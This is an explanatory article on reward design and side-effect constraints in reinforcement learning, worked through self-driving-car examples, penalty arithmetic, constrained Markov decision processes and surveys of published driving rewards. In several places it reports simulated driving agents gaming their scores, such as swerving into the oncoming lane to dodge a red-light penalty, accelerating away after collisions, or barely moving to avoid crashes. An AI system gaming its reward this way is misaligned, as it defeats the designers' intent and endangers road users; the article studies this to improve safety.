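# Side-effect constraints in reinforcement learning, explained through the self-driving car

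## The driving example and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a score rises or falls, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Researchers use it to teach cars to drive, mostly in simulators. Its best-known weakness is that the program learns whatever raises the score, and a score written in advance leaves out a great deal. A side-effect constraint is a requirement that designers add to keep the program from doing damage on the way to its goal. The self-driving car is a good example because most people know what acceptable driving looks like and can tell when a rule has led to bad driving.

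Suppose a self-driving car is rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly. It earns 1,000 points on arrival, minus one for each second of the trip, so a clean 600-second trip earns 400 points. If the car saves ten seconds by squeezing past a row of parked cars and tearing off a wing mirror, it earns 410, so training favours that trip. If the impact also delays the car by 30 seconds, the trip takes 620 seconds and earns 380, so training favours the clean trip, but only because of the lost time. A crash that wrecks the car earns nothing, because the car never arrives. The reward doesn't include the damage to the mirror, so the totals would be the same if the car hit a cyclist instead and was delayed by the same amount.

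Something similar happens in CARLA, a simulator that many driving researchers use for testing. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a model that learned from examples of successful driving rather than from rewards. The model often kept accelerating after a collision, which can raise its overall test score despite the collision penalties because the car gets clear of the scene and resumes its route.

A simple rule such as "never come within one metre of anything" would save the mirrors, but it would also leave the car stuck behind a delivery van in a narrow street, where the gap beside the van is wide enough for the car but not for the car plus a metre on each side. A human driver would slow down and creep through. The rule uses a distance margin, a minimum gap that stands in for the risk of harm. It leaves the car over-constrained, meaning that its rules exclude acceptable driving as well as harmful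 driving. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) recounts a real case in Boston, where driverless cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward, startle the birds and carry on.

Both failures can appear in a single set of tests. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), two agents that learned from reward code written by a language model had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930. Another agent, whose goals described only what to avoid, had a collision rate of 0.063, but it had learned to avoid collisions by hardly moving, covering just 111 metres per episode and completing 0.72 of a route. The first two agents collided at about half a kilometre per hour, so their collision rates show how often they hit something but very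 little about how much harm they would have done.

### Agent, policy, reward, episode

The agent is the part that chooses actions, here the driving software. Everything outside it, from the road surface to the other drivers, is the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy might make the car brake nine times out of ten in a given state and swerve the tenth.

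The reward function is the numerical score that training tries to maximise over time. An episode is one complete run, such as a single trip, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, R is the reward function, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the car follows the policy. The averaging matters for safety because a crash that happens on one trip in ten thousand gets a weight of one ten-thousandth, however badly people are hurt.

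*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives a recent working example. The researchers trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of the same policy driving the moving cars. Ten times a second, the software picks a steering angle and an acceleration from a short list. An episode lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds. A car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint on its route and loses points for collisions, red lights and harsh acceleration. To get a varied population of drivers, the researchers drew each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1. As a result, some cars avoid collisions above all else, and others largely ignore them.

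### Side effects and indifference

A side effect is an effect of the agent's behaviour that its task did not require and its designer did not intend. Much of the later literature takes its statement of the problem from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. They argue that a designer who writes an objective about only one task "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest of the environment.

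Indifference to the vase means that two runs differing only in the state of the vase get the same score. If two routes were equally fast, whether the vase survived would be a matter of chance. But routes are seldom equally fast, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task. In the wing mirror example, that advantage was ten seconds.

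Sisask and colleagues had this problem with stop signs. Their map stored stop lines and give-way lines as one kind of object, and give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, so they did not penalize crossing either. Their cars then often ran stop signs on CARLA's test routes. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle at the junction that the car had to deal with. In 24%, the car did stop to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. They suggest that the missing penalty may have caused the violations. The pattern fits this explanation well, since the cars mostly stopped to avoid collisions rather than to obey the sign alone.

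Reward hacking is a related fault, in which the agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Some of the same cars avoided the penalty for running red lights by swinging into the oncoming lane, because the line that triggers the penalty spans only the lane entering the junction. The researchers estimate that this manoeuvre accounts for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected. A side effect happens without any such trick, when the agent damages something the designer left out of the score.

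Not every side effect needs to be prevented. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on reinforcement learning, describes a delivery robot told to be as quick as possible. It should not run over cats, but outdoors it may not be able to avoid running over ants. Somebody has to decide which of the two matters, because the goal of being quick doesn't settle that.

### The two parts of the true reward

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward a designer has in mind into two components. R_task covers what the agent is for, and R_env covers how it should behave in its surroundings whatever its task. For a car, R_task is simply to reach the address soon. Knox and colleagues list attributes that might belong in a driving score, and only progress and travel time clearly describe the task. The others are collisions,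 obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside, including pedestrians, cyclists, other motorists and the climate.

R_env is harder to write, partly because there is always more for it to cover. Lindner and colleagues connect it with the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A full description of an action has to state what changes and also everything that stays the same. A designer who builds a car to make trips has no particular reason to think about puddles, or about a child's chalk drawing on the road. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption.

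Testing is also of limited help. If R_task has a gap, the car fails to arrive and somebody soon notices. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically difficult to identify at design time. A gap in R_env may stay hidden until the car reaches a street where it matters.

People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so R_env consists largely of things not to disturb. A designer could therefore penalise any large change to the world instead of listing those things. Lindner and colleagues call this shortcut a coarse approximation. It is even coarser for a car, because driving anywhere changes a good deal, and most of those changes are harmless.

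### Penalties, constraints and physical safeguards

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unwanted event. A constraint counts unwanted events in a second score, the cost function, and requires the cost to stay within a stated limit regardless of the reward. A physical safeguard is separate from the scoring and prevents the agent from causing the harmful outcome.

Physical safeguards, where available, are the simplest of these. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for training robots to respect safety limits, came with the example of a robot arm in a factory. Engineers can put a barrier around the arm or shut it down whenever a person comes too close. A car has to share the street with the people it might hit, so their safety depends mostly on how the car's behavior is scored.

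Published driving rewards contain many penalties. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists subtler penalties, including a moderate deduction when a pedestrian enters a predefined safety buffer around the car. This treats a distance margin as a penalty rather than a constraint. If coming within a metre only incurs a penalty, the car can still get past the van and take the deduction, whereas a constraint with a limit of zero keeps it where it is.

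The freedom to accept a penalty and proceed also worries people. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) argues against treating a broken rule as a deduction from the reward, because if the reward has no upper bound, a large enough reward could make the violation worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation fails too. An agent with a reward of −5 would raise it to zero by breaking the rule, and a second violation would add no further penalty. The agent in that work therefore estimates future reward and future violations separately.

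Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, describe the separation of reward and cost as one between "do"s and "don't"s. They expect the "don't"s to carry over from job to job, since a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. They also report the main objection, that somebody still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, so constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. They reply that a program could learn the cost function from human data, as it can a reward. The one-metre rule still suggests that the critics have a point, because it keeps cost apart from reward as recommended but uses the wrong cost.

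### Wrong specification and harm during learning

A car can also do damage when its designer has specified the reward correctly. Early in training, its actions are close to random, and it may hit something because it has not yet learned that doing so lowers its reward. Researchers call the problem of preventing such harm safe exploration. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small test environments, lists it separately from avoiding side effects.

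Lindner and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the reward specification from harm caused by the learning process by imagining an oracle that finds the best possible policy for the reward as written. Harm that this policy would still cause comes from the specification, and they limit their discussion of side effects to that kind. Harm that would disappear comes from the learning process. The torn-off mirror is a specification problem because the best policy for a speed-only reward tears it off, whereas a wild swerve in the first hour of training is a learning problem.

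The seagull case is less clear-cut, because it depends on what the Boston cars' program forbade. If it forbade only contact, the fault was in the car's model of the birds, since a perfect planner would have predicted that they move when a car edges towards them. If it forbade getting close, the car would have stayed stuck however much it learned.

Nobody gets hurt when the training happens in a simulator. Sisask and colleagues trained two models, one for the equivalent of 630 years of driving and the other for 57, in no more than ten days each. But even that much practice doesn't correct a faulty reward, as the stop signs showed.

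### The example in the literature

The driving example has no single source, and authors change its details to suit their point. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. This is the best policy if only travel time counts. Knox and colleagues focus on the passenger, who may experience hard acceleration and jerky driving if the score includes progress but omits comfort.

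OpenAI's version, from the 2019 release of Safety Gym, is one of the clearest because it expresses both rewards and penalties in money. The car earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. If the designers set the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be worth the fines. OpenAI proposes that the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let training adjust the fine until the car meets that rate.

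OpenAI uses the driving example to illustrate safe exploration. Under Lindner and colleagues' test, however, the reckless car is a case of wrong specification, because a perfect learner with the same reward would drive just as recklessly. Ray and colleagues recommend constraints for both specification and exploration. A designer cannot work out before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety, and a fixed penalty that eventually produces safe driving guarantees nothing about collisions during training.

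## When a penalty for crashing is too small to matter

OpenAI gives no figures for its car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Some invented figures show how large the fine has to be. Suppose a trip pays 10. A careful car completes two trips an hour without a collision and earns 20. A reckless car completes three trips an hour but has 0.1 collisions per trip, or 0.3 an hour. With a fine of F, the reckless car's hourly earnings are:

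3 × 10 − 0.3 × F = 30 − 0.3F

Reckless driving earns more reward than the 20 from careful driving whenever the penalty for crashing is below about 33. The reckless car earns 21 with a penalty of 30, but only 18 with a penalty of 40.

If these are the only two ways to drive, a penalty of 30 prevents no more collisions than a penalty of 5, because reckless driving still has the higher total reward under either one. The break-even penalty is the extra reward divided by the extra collisions, here 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, so it rises as collisions become rarer. If the reckless car hit something only once in 1,000 trips, it would have 0.003 collisions an hour, and the penalty would have to exceed about 3,333.

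Sisask and colleagues saw something similar in the cars they trained with randomly drawn collision weights. A car that hit another vehicle lost points equal to its weight multiplied by 1 + v/10, where v is its speed in metres per second. A car with a weight of 0.1 therefore lost 0.2 points in a collision at 36 km/h, less than the 0.25 it earned at the next waypoint. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a weight below 0.1, although just under a fifth of randomly drawn pairs would include such a car. Hitting the edge of the road had a separate weight. Cars with very low values hit the edge more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. The researchers suggest that hitting the edge brings little benefit unless the weight is very low.

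The researchers ran their benchmark tests with every weight at its maximum and still judged the collision rate too high for real roads. A larger penalty makes risky driving less rewarding, but some collisions come from a lack of skill.

### A crash halfway compared with a parked car

A penalty for crashing can be large enough to favour careful driving over reckless driving and still be far too small. Knox and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing driving with not driving. They surveyed 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten described its scoring and training set-up thoroughly, so they got the missing details for the other nine from the authors. They could then estimate the total reward of a given drive for nine of the ten.

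They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. They assume that anyone with a stake in the outcome would choose the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher score. This happens easily when a car earns points along the way. If a 10-kilometre trip earns one point per kilometre and a crash loses three, the car that crashes halfway ends up with two points and the parked car with none.

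At least 13 of the 19 publications also used reward shaping, which adds points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. A car that crashes halfway through a trip keeps the points it has already collected. Shaping can also be wrong for the situation. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

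The two reward functions that ranked the crash below the parked car could still allow far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same score on average:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

A car gets a higher total reward, G, by driving than by staying parked if its chance of finishing the trip safely is above the break-even point, p. The seven reward functions that failed the first test have no break-even point, because under them even a certain crash scores better than staying parked.

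The 40-point penalty that was enough to discourage reckless driving is too small here. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip scores 10, a parked car scores 0, and a crash halfway scores −40 because the car takes the penalty and earns nothing for the trip. Driving then breaks even with parking when p is 0.8, or four completed trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, that is one collision every 45 kilometres. A car that crashes every 50 kilometres would therefore score better by driving than by staying parked.

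Human drivers do far better than that. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, and one per 24,800 kilometres in harder settings such as San Francisco. For the break-even point to be 800,000 kilometres, the fine would have to be about 800,000, or 80,000 times the fare. Even matching the San Francisco figure would take a fine of almost 2,500 fares.

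None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even the most cautious of the nine would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. The human crash rates are rough because they count only crashes that the police recorded, but the estimate for drunk teenagers would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,000 to change the result for even the most cautious reward function.

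Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their numbers. All eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. This can produce a car that drives well in the tests even though nobody has considered how many trips a collision should be worth.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money instead. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a trip is worth $10, one death would cancel out the value of 1.16 million trips. Injuries and damage would need their own prices, but this approach gives the designer a reason for choosing one number over another.

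### Rewards published since the survey

The survey describes research rewards from before 2021, and later reviewers have also criticised how researchers score driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, fault rewards for how they combine competing objectives and for ignoring the driving context, and propose work on a framework for validating rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real-world driving. Several newer papers publish enough numbers for a reader to repeat at least part of Knox and colleagues' calculation.

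*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) cites Knox and colleagues, but its own reward fails the first test. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision ends the episode and deducts one point. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway through the route therefore scores 49, while a parked car scores 0.

A car that crashes loses more than the one-point penalty, because it also gives up whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route. It loses 91 points in all if it crashes after a tenth of the route, but only two if it crashes with 99% of the route done. The researchers ran into a version of this problem in nuPlan, a simulator with 15-second scenes in which a car could finish its route early and then had no reward left to lose. Cars trained there drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. The researchers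 fixed this by giving the car a bonus of 0.4 points for every tenth of a second throughout the scene, so that it would always lose some reward by crashing.

In *SceneFactory* (2026), the penalty is 6 points for a collision, which also removes the car from the scene, and 0.05 for idling. If the idling penalty applies in full at every step, a car that sits still for more than 120 steps receives a larger total penalty than one that crashes immediately. The paper says that tuning the weights took extensive iteration, so some researchers still use trial and error. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a move away from fixed, hand-set weights. Some newer methods learn the weights from expert drivers, and others have a language model write the reward and revise it based on training results.

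*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) makes it harder for the car to gain from a crash. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides, or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area, a score of −5 replaces everything it earned in that stretch. The car therefore gets no credit for progress just before the crash, although it would keep its reward from earlier stretches.

A reward function can penalize crashes and still favor a dangerous trip. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* gives a car 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If every trip ends in one of these two ways, setting off scores better on average than staying parked whenever the chance of arriving safely is above 37.5%. A car with a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian would average +1 by setting off and 0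 by staying parked. This calculation leaves out the smaller rewards during the drive and any separate cost function, which could still rule out such a trip.

Cornelisse and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for each collision, but a car can keep driving after it crashes. A car that crashes once and then reaches the goal gets 0.25, which is more than a parked car gets. The cars are meant to simulate traffic for testing other systems, so the standard for real roads applies less directly. The researchers estimate that the cars crash about once every 30 minutes.

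Researchers don't seem to have an agreed scale for collision penalties. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two networks with the same architecture but different rewards, with a collision weight of 0.5 in one and 3 in the other.

### Why a heavy penalty can stop a beginner from driving

Some designers keep the penalty small on purpose. A car crashes constantly at the start of training, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stay parked. Suppose a beginner crashes on 90% of its trips and earns a reward of 10 for each completed trip. With a crash penalty of 40, setting off scores 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 40 = −35 on average, while staying parked scores 0. Driving scores better than parking only if the penalty is below about 1.1. Knox and colleagues point out that a car that stays parked has correctly learned that it isn't yet safe enough to drive. But it also doesn't get the practice it needs.

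Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this happens during training. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so almost all its feedback is negative. Training then makes the actions that came before the penalties less likely, including accelerating, and the cars can end up stopped on the road. One remedy is to have the cars try enough different actions that some cars reach the goal early on. Another is to remove a car when it crashes without penalizing it, so that it loses only the chance to reach the goal. Early feedback is then mostly zero rather than negative.

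Jaeger and colleagues give the same reason for keeping their one-point penalty small, which is to avoid punishing a car for starting to drive. They also found that a car can learn to stay still for reasons that have little to do with the collision penalty. An older reward called Roach gave credit for good position and orientation, which a stationary car can have. When they trained with larger batches of data, cars using Roach stayed still on many routes, and their average driving score fell from 34 to 2. With the new reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

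Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can deal with the beginner's problem without keeping the penalty low permanently. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it gradually to its true value as the car improves. In the example, a car that crashes on one trip in 100 still gains by driving at any fine below 990, and at one crash in 100,000 trips the limit is about a million. The fine can therefore rise a long way before the car does better by not driving, as long as its skill keeps up. The designer decides the final value in advance, whereas OpenAI proposes letting training find it.

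Knox and colleagues proposed this reply but left demonstrating it to future work. Jaeger and colleagues' results show that a small penalty can also produce better driving than earlier methods did. On CARLA routes, their car's vehicle-collision figure was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, and its pedestrian-collision figure was 0.01, compared with 0.45. Under their reward, a car gets the highest possible score by finishing its route without breaking any rules, so a sufficiently skilled car has no reason to crash.

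A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked matters more when the car can't remove the risk by driving better. On an icy night, a sensible driver may decide not to go out. If the reward scores half a trip and a crash above no trip, it gives the car no incentive to stay parked.

### Accidents too rare to learn from

Making the penalty large enough creates a statistical problem, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua describe in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). Their example is a car learning to overtake. An attempt without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. An accident scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average score by p × r.

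Let p be one in a million. With a penalty of 1,000, accidents lower the average score by only 0.001. If taking that risk lets the car complete 1% more of its overtakes, and each extra success changes the score from −1 to 1, the average rises by 0.02, which more than offsets the penalty. To ensure that the penalty outweighs any possible gain, the designer has to set r well above 1/p, which here is a million. In the taxi example, the break-even fine likewise rose as collisions became rarer.

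The large penalty makes the scores very noisy. The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The accidents alone contribute p × r² to the average square, and the average itself can be no further from zero than p × r + (1 − p). This gives:

Variance ≥ p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)²

If p is one in a million and r is ten million, the first term is 100 million and the second is about 121. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 10,000, even though all but one attempt in a million score between −1 and 1.

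The penalty is therefore almost always absent from the scores used in training. Accidents lower the true average by 10 points, but a batch of 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no accident, and then its scores give no sign that the car is doing anything dangerous. About one batch in 100 contains an accident, which lowers that batch's average by 1,000 points. Training adjusts the policy according to these scores, so the policy would go for long periods without any correction for accidents and then get a single huge one.

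A smaller penalty reduces the noise accidents cause and their effect on the average score by the same proportion, so it doesn't make them easier to detect. At this accident rate, the noise stays about 1,000 times as large as the effect. Programmers often reduce noise by subtracting a typical score, called a baseline, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough, because the estimate of the baseline would be just as unstable. They also note that the car has only one accident per million attempts on average, and they would like the accident probability, p, to be as low as one in a billion.

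Simulators have since become fast enough to run far more than a million attempts. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes training on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with one eight-processor machine generating 42 years of experience per hour. The resulting policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. If a trip is 10 kilometres, the training distance equals 160 million trips. The expected number of accidents over that distance is 160 at a rate of one per million trips, but only 0.16 at one per billion. The problem therefore remains at the accident rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted.

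Also, only accidents count as evidence in their lower bound. A beginner has plenty of accidents to learn from, and a designer can penalise near misses as well. Jaeger and colleagues reduce the car's reward when a one-second forecast shows it overlapping with another road user. Such signals are much more common than crashes, but they're useful only to the extent that near misses predict harm.

Jaeger and colleagues avoid the noise by keeping the whole score within about 100 points, but this means very rare accidents hardly count. Even a crash that loses the car all its points for the route lowers the average score by only about 0.0001 points if it happens once in a million trips.

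### Safety rules outside the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the safety rules should not be part of what the car learns. They split the policy in two. The learned part chooses a set of goals, which they call Desires, based on the traffic. The second part is an ordinary planning program, unchanged by training, that turns those goals into a path for the car.

The goals consist of a target speed, a position across the lanes and a label for every other vehicle, which indicates whether the car should give way to that vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path. The planner searches for the best path over the next second, in steps of a tenth of a second, and penalizes each possible path for departing from the goals. For example, if the car is to give way, it should reach the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. A path that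 gets there only 0.2 seconds after the other vehicle receives a penalty of 0.3.

The planner can accept penalties of this kind when every other path is worse. Under the safety rules, however, it discards any path that leaves the roadway or passes close to where it predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time, no matter how fast or comfortable that path is. If the rules work, the reward no longer needs an enormous accident penalty, and the learned part can train on scores between −1 and 1. The variance of such scores is at most 1, compared with 100 million in the example above.

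Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this arrangement always ensures safety, but its safety depends on the rules and on the predictions behind them. If another driver swerves in a way the planner did not predict, a path can satisfy every rule and still end in a crash. The rule against passing close to other vehicles is also a distance margin, and the car can get stuck if the margin is too wide.

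The researchers tried the method on a double merge, where cars enter a stretch of road from both sides and some need to cross to the other side before it ends. The learned part began by imitating human drivers, then practised in a simulator. Two groups of simulated cars took turns learning for ten rounds, with the other group providing the traffic. Each attempt involved roughly 250 decisions, which added more noise, so the researchers arranged the decisions in a hierarchy. Once the car had decided to change lanes, it could learn how to treat the nearby vehicles from episodes of two or three seconds. The test relied on proprietary software and data, and the researchers call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They left comparison with other methods to future work.

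## Limiting the average number of collisions

In OpenAI's proposal, the designer sets the collision rate and training finds the fine. The model behind it comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Ray and colleagues call the model the de facto standard for stating limits in constrained reinforcement learning, and most later work either uses it or reacts against it.

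### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent in its environment. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a budget d. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π, its expected cost adds up the costs of an episode in the same way:

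J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ]

The problem is then to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, J_c is the average number of collisions per episode. The constraint is feasible if at least one policy keeps J_c within the budget, and the solution is the one with the highest expected reward among those policies. A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own budget. Many versions also discount later costs, so a late collision counts for less than an early one, and the budget no longer limits a simple count of collisions.

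### A fine that training adjusts

The multiplier method turns this into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. It charges the car a fine λ for each unit of cost and combines everything into one score, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the policy to raise the score at the current fine, exactly as it would with a fixed penalty. It then measures the average cost and adjusts the fine:

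new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast the fine changes. The fine rises while the car is over its collision budget and falls while it is under, but it never drops below zero, because a negative fine would reward the car for crashing.

Reckless driving earns the car 30 an hour with 0.3 collisions, and careful driving earns 20 with none. In this example, the budget is 0.03 collisions an hour, the step size is 10, the fine starts at zero, and the car always adopts whichever style scores better. Reckless driving is 0.27 over budget, so the fine rises by 2.7 a round. After 13 rounds it is 35.1, above the break-even value of about 33.3, and the car switches to careful driving. Careful driving is 0.03 under budget, so the fine falls by 0.3 a round. Six rounds later it is just below break-even, and the car drives recklessly again. One reckless round raises the fine to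 36, nine careful rounds bring it back to 33.3, and the cycle repeats. One round in ten is reckless, so the average is exactly 0.03 collisions an hour.

Real training changes the policy gradually, but the swings still occur, and they matter if training stops while the car is driving recklessly. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested a version that steadies the fine with a controller like those used in thermostats. At the easiest level, in every task where either method went over budget during training, this version went over less than the plain method did.

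The method doesn't make rare accidents easier to learn from. Suppose the budget is the human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, and the fine changes after every batch of 10,000 kilometres. A car exactly on budget would crash in about one batch in 80. A car that crashed ten times as often would still complete 88% of its batches without a crash, and the fine would fall after each of them.

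### The budget as a price

OpenAI is partly right that with constraints "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". If the fare in the example doubled, the break-even fine would double to about 67, and a fixed fine of 40 would no longer deter reckless driving. A budget of 0.03 would still produce 0.03 collisions an hour, without anyone having to recalculate it.

The designer still has to choose the budget of 0.03 collisions an hour. Each extra 0.01 lets the car drive recklessly in another 3.3% of hours and earn another 0.33 an hour, so the car gains 33.3 in reward for each additional collision, or a little over three fares. A designer who looks only at the budget may miss this trade-off. The multiplier settles at about the same value, however, so the designer can check it after training and consider whether a collision is worth three fares.

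Ray and colleagues defend budgets by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. This suits the example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out, since charge left over at the station is worth little. For collisions, it is hard to name such a point other than zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that using a positive budget confuses the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues take the other side for driving, where unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety unattainable. Zero collisions may therefore be the right aim but a limit that no moving car can satisfy.

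The reward given up to reduce collisions also changes with the budget, so a designer who knows the loss at one budget can't assume it will be the same at a stricter one. Tomilin and colleagues trained robots with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and found that lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a small robot car that follows a lane by camera. The car earned reward for distance travelled and had one budget for its average distance from the lane centre and another for collisions. With a lane budget of 5 centimetres, it steered left and right more often, kept closer to the centre and covered less ground than with 7.5 centimetres.

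The same experiment shows how far a trained policy can miss its budget. The limit was 0.02 collisions per episode. A car that chose from a short list of actions averaged 0.17, more than eight times the limit, and one with continuous controls averaged 0.05. Cars trained with fixed weights did worse, at 0.38 and 0.34, and on average also strayed further from the centre and covered less distance. Fixed weights that lose on all three measures were probably poor ones, so the comparison flatters the multiplier somewhat. (The paper's printed update rule has a minus sign that would lower the fine for a car over budget. This is presumably a misprint, since the tighter budget did produce closer lane keeping.)

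### Dangerous hours within a safe average

With a budget of 0.03 collisions an hour, the best policy in the taxi example is a mixture in which the car drives recklessly in 10% of hours and carefully in the rest. It earns 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 an hour and averages 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 collisions, which meets the limit. But a passenger who gets in during a reckless hour is in as much danger as if there were no limit. If each of the three trips in that hour has a 10% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 27%.

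A real car need not toss a coin every hour for this to happen. It could have all its permitted collisions at one awkward junction, or on wet nights, and drive perfectly otherwise. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to average limits because they can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs.

An alternative is to limit the probability of any collision during the hour. The mixture has a probability of 0.1 × 27%, or 2.7%, so it also meets a 3% limit. An average limit of 0.03 guarantees a probability of at most 3%, because every hour with a collision adds at least one to the count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relationship to turn a probability limit δ into an average one. Over T + 1 steps, it assigns 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe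 step, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is zero or less, the car averages at most δ unsafe steps, and the chance of having any is at most δ.

Limiting the probability of a collision doesn't limit the average number of collisions in the same way. A car that has a 2% chance each hour of hitting five parked cars, and otherwise hits nothing, meets the 3% probability limit but averages 0.1 collisions an hour. The probability also depends on the period measured, since a 2.7% chance of a collision per hour grows to 67% over a 40-hour week.

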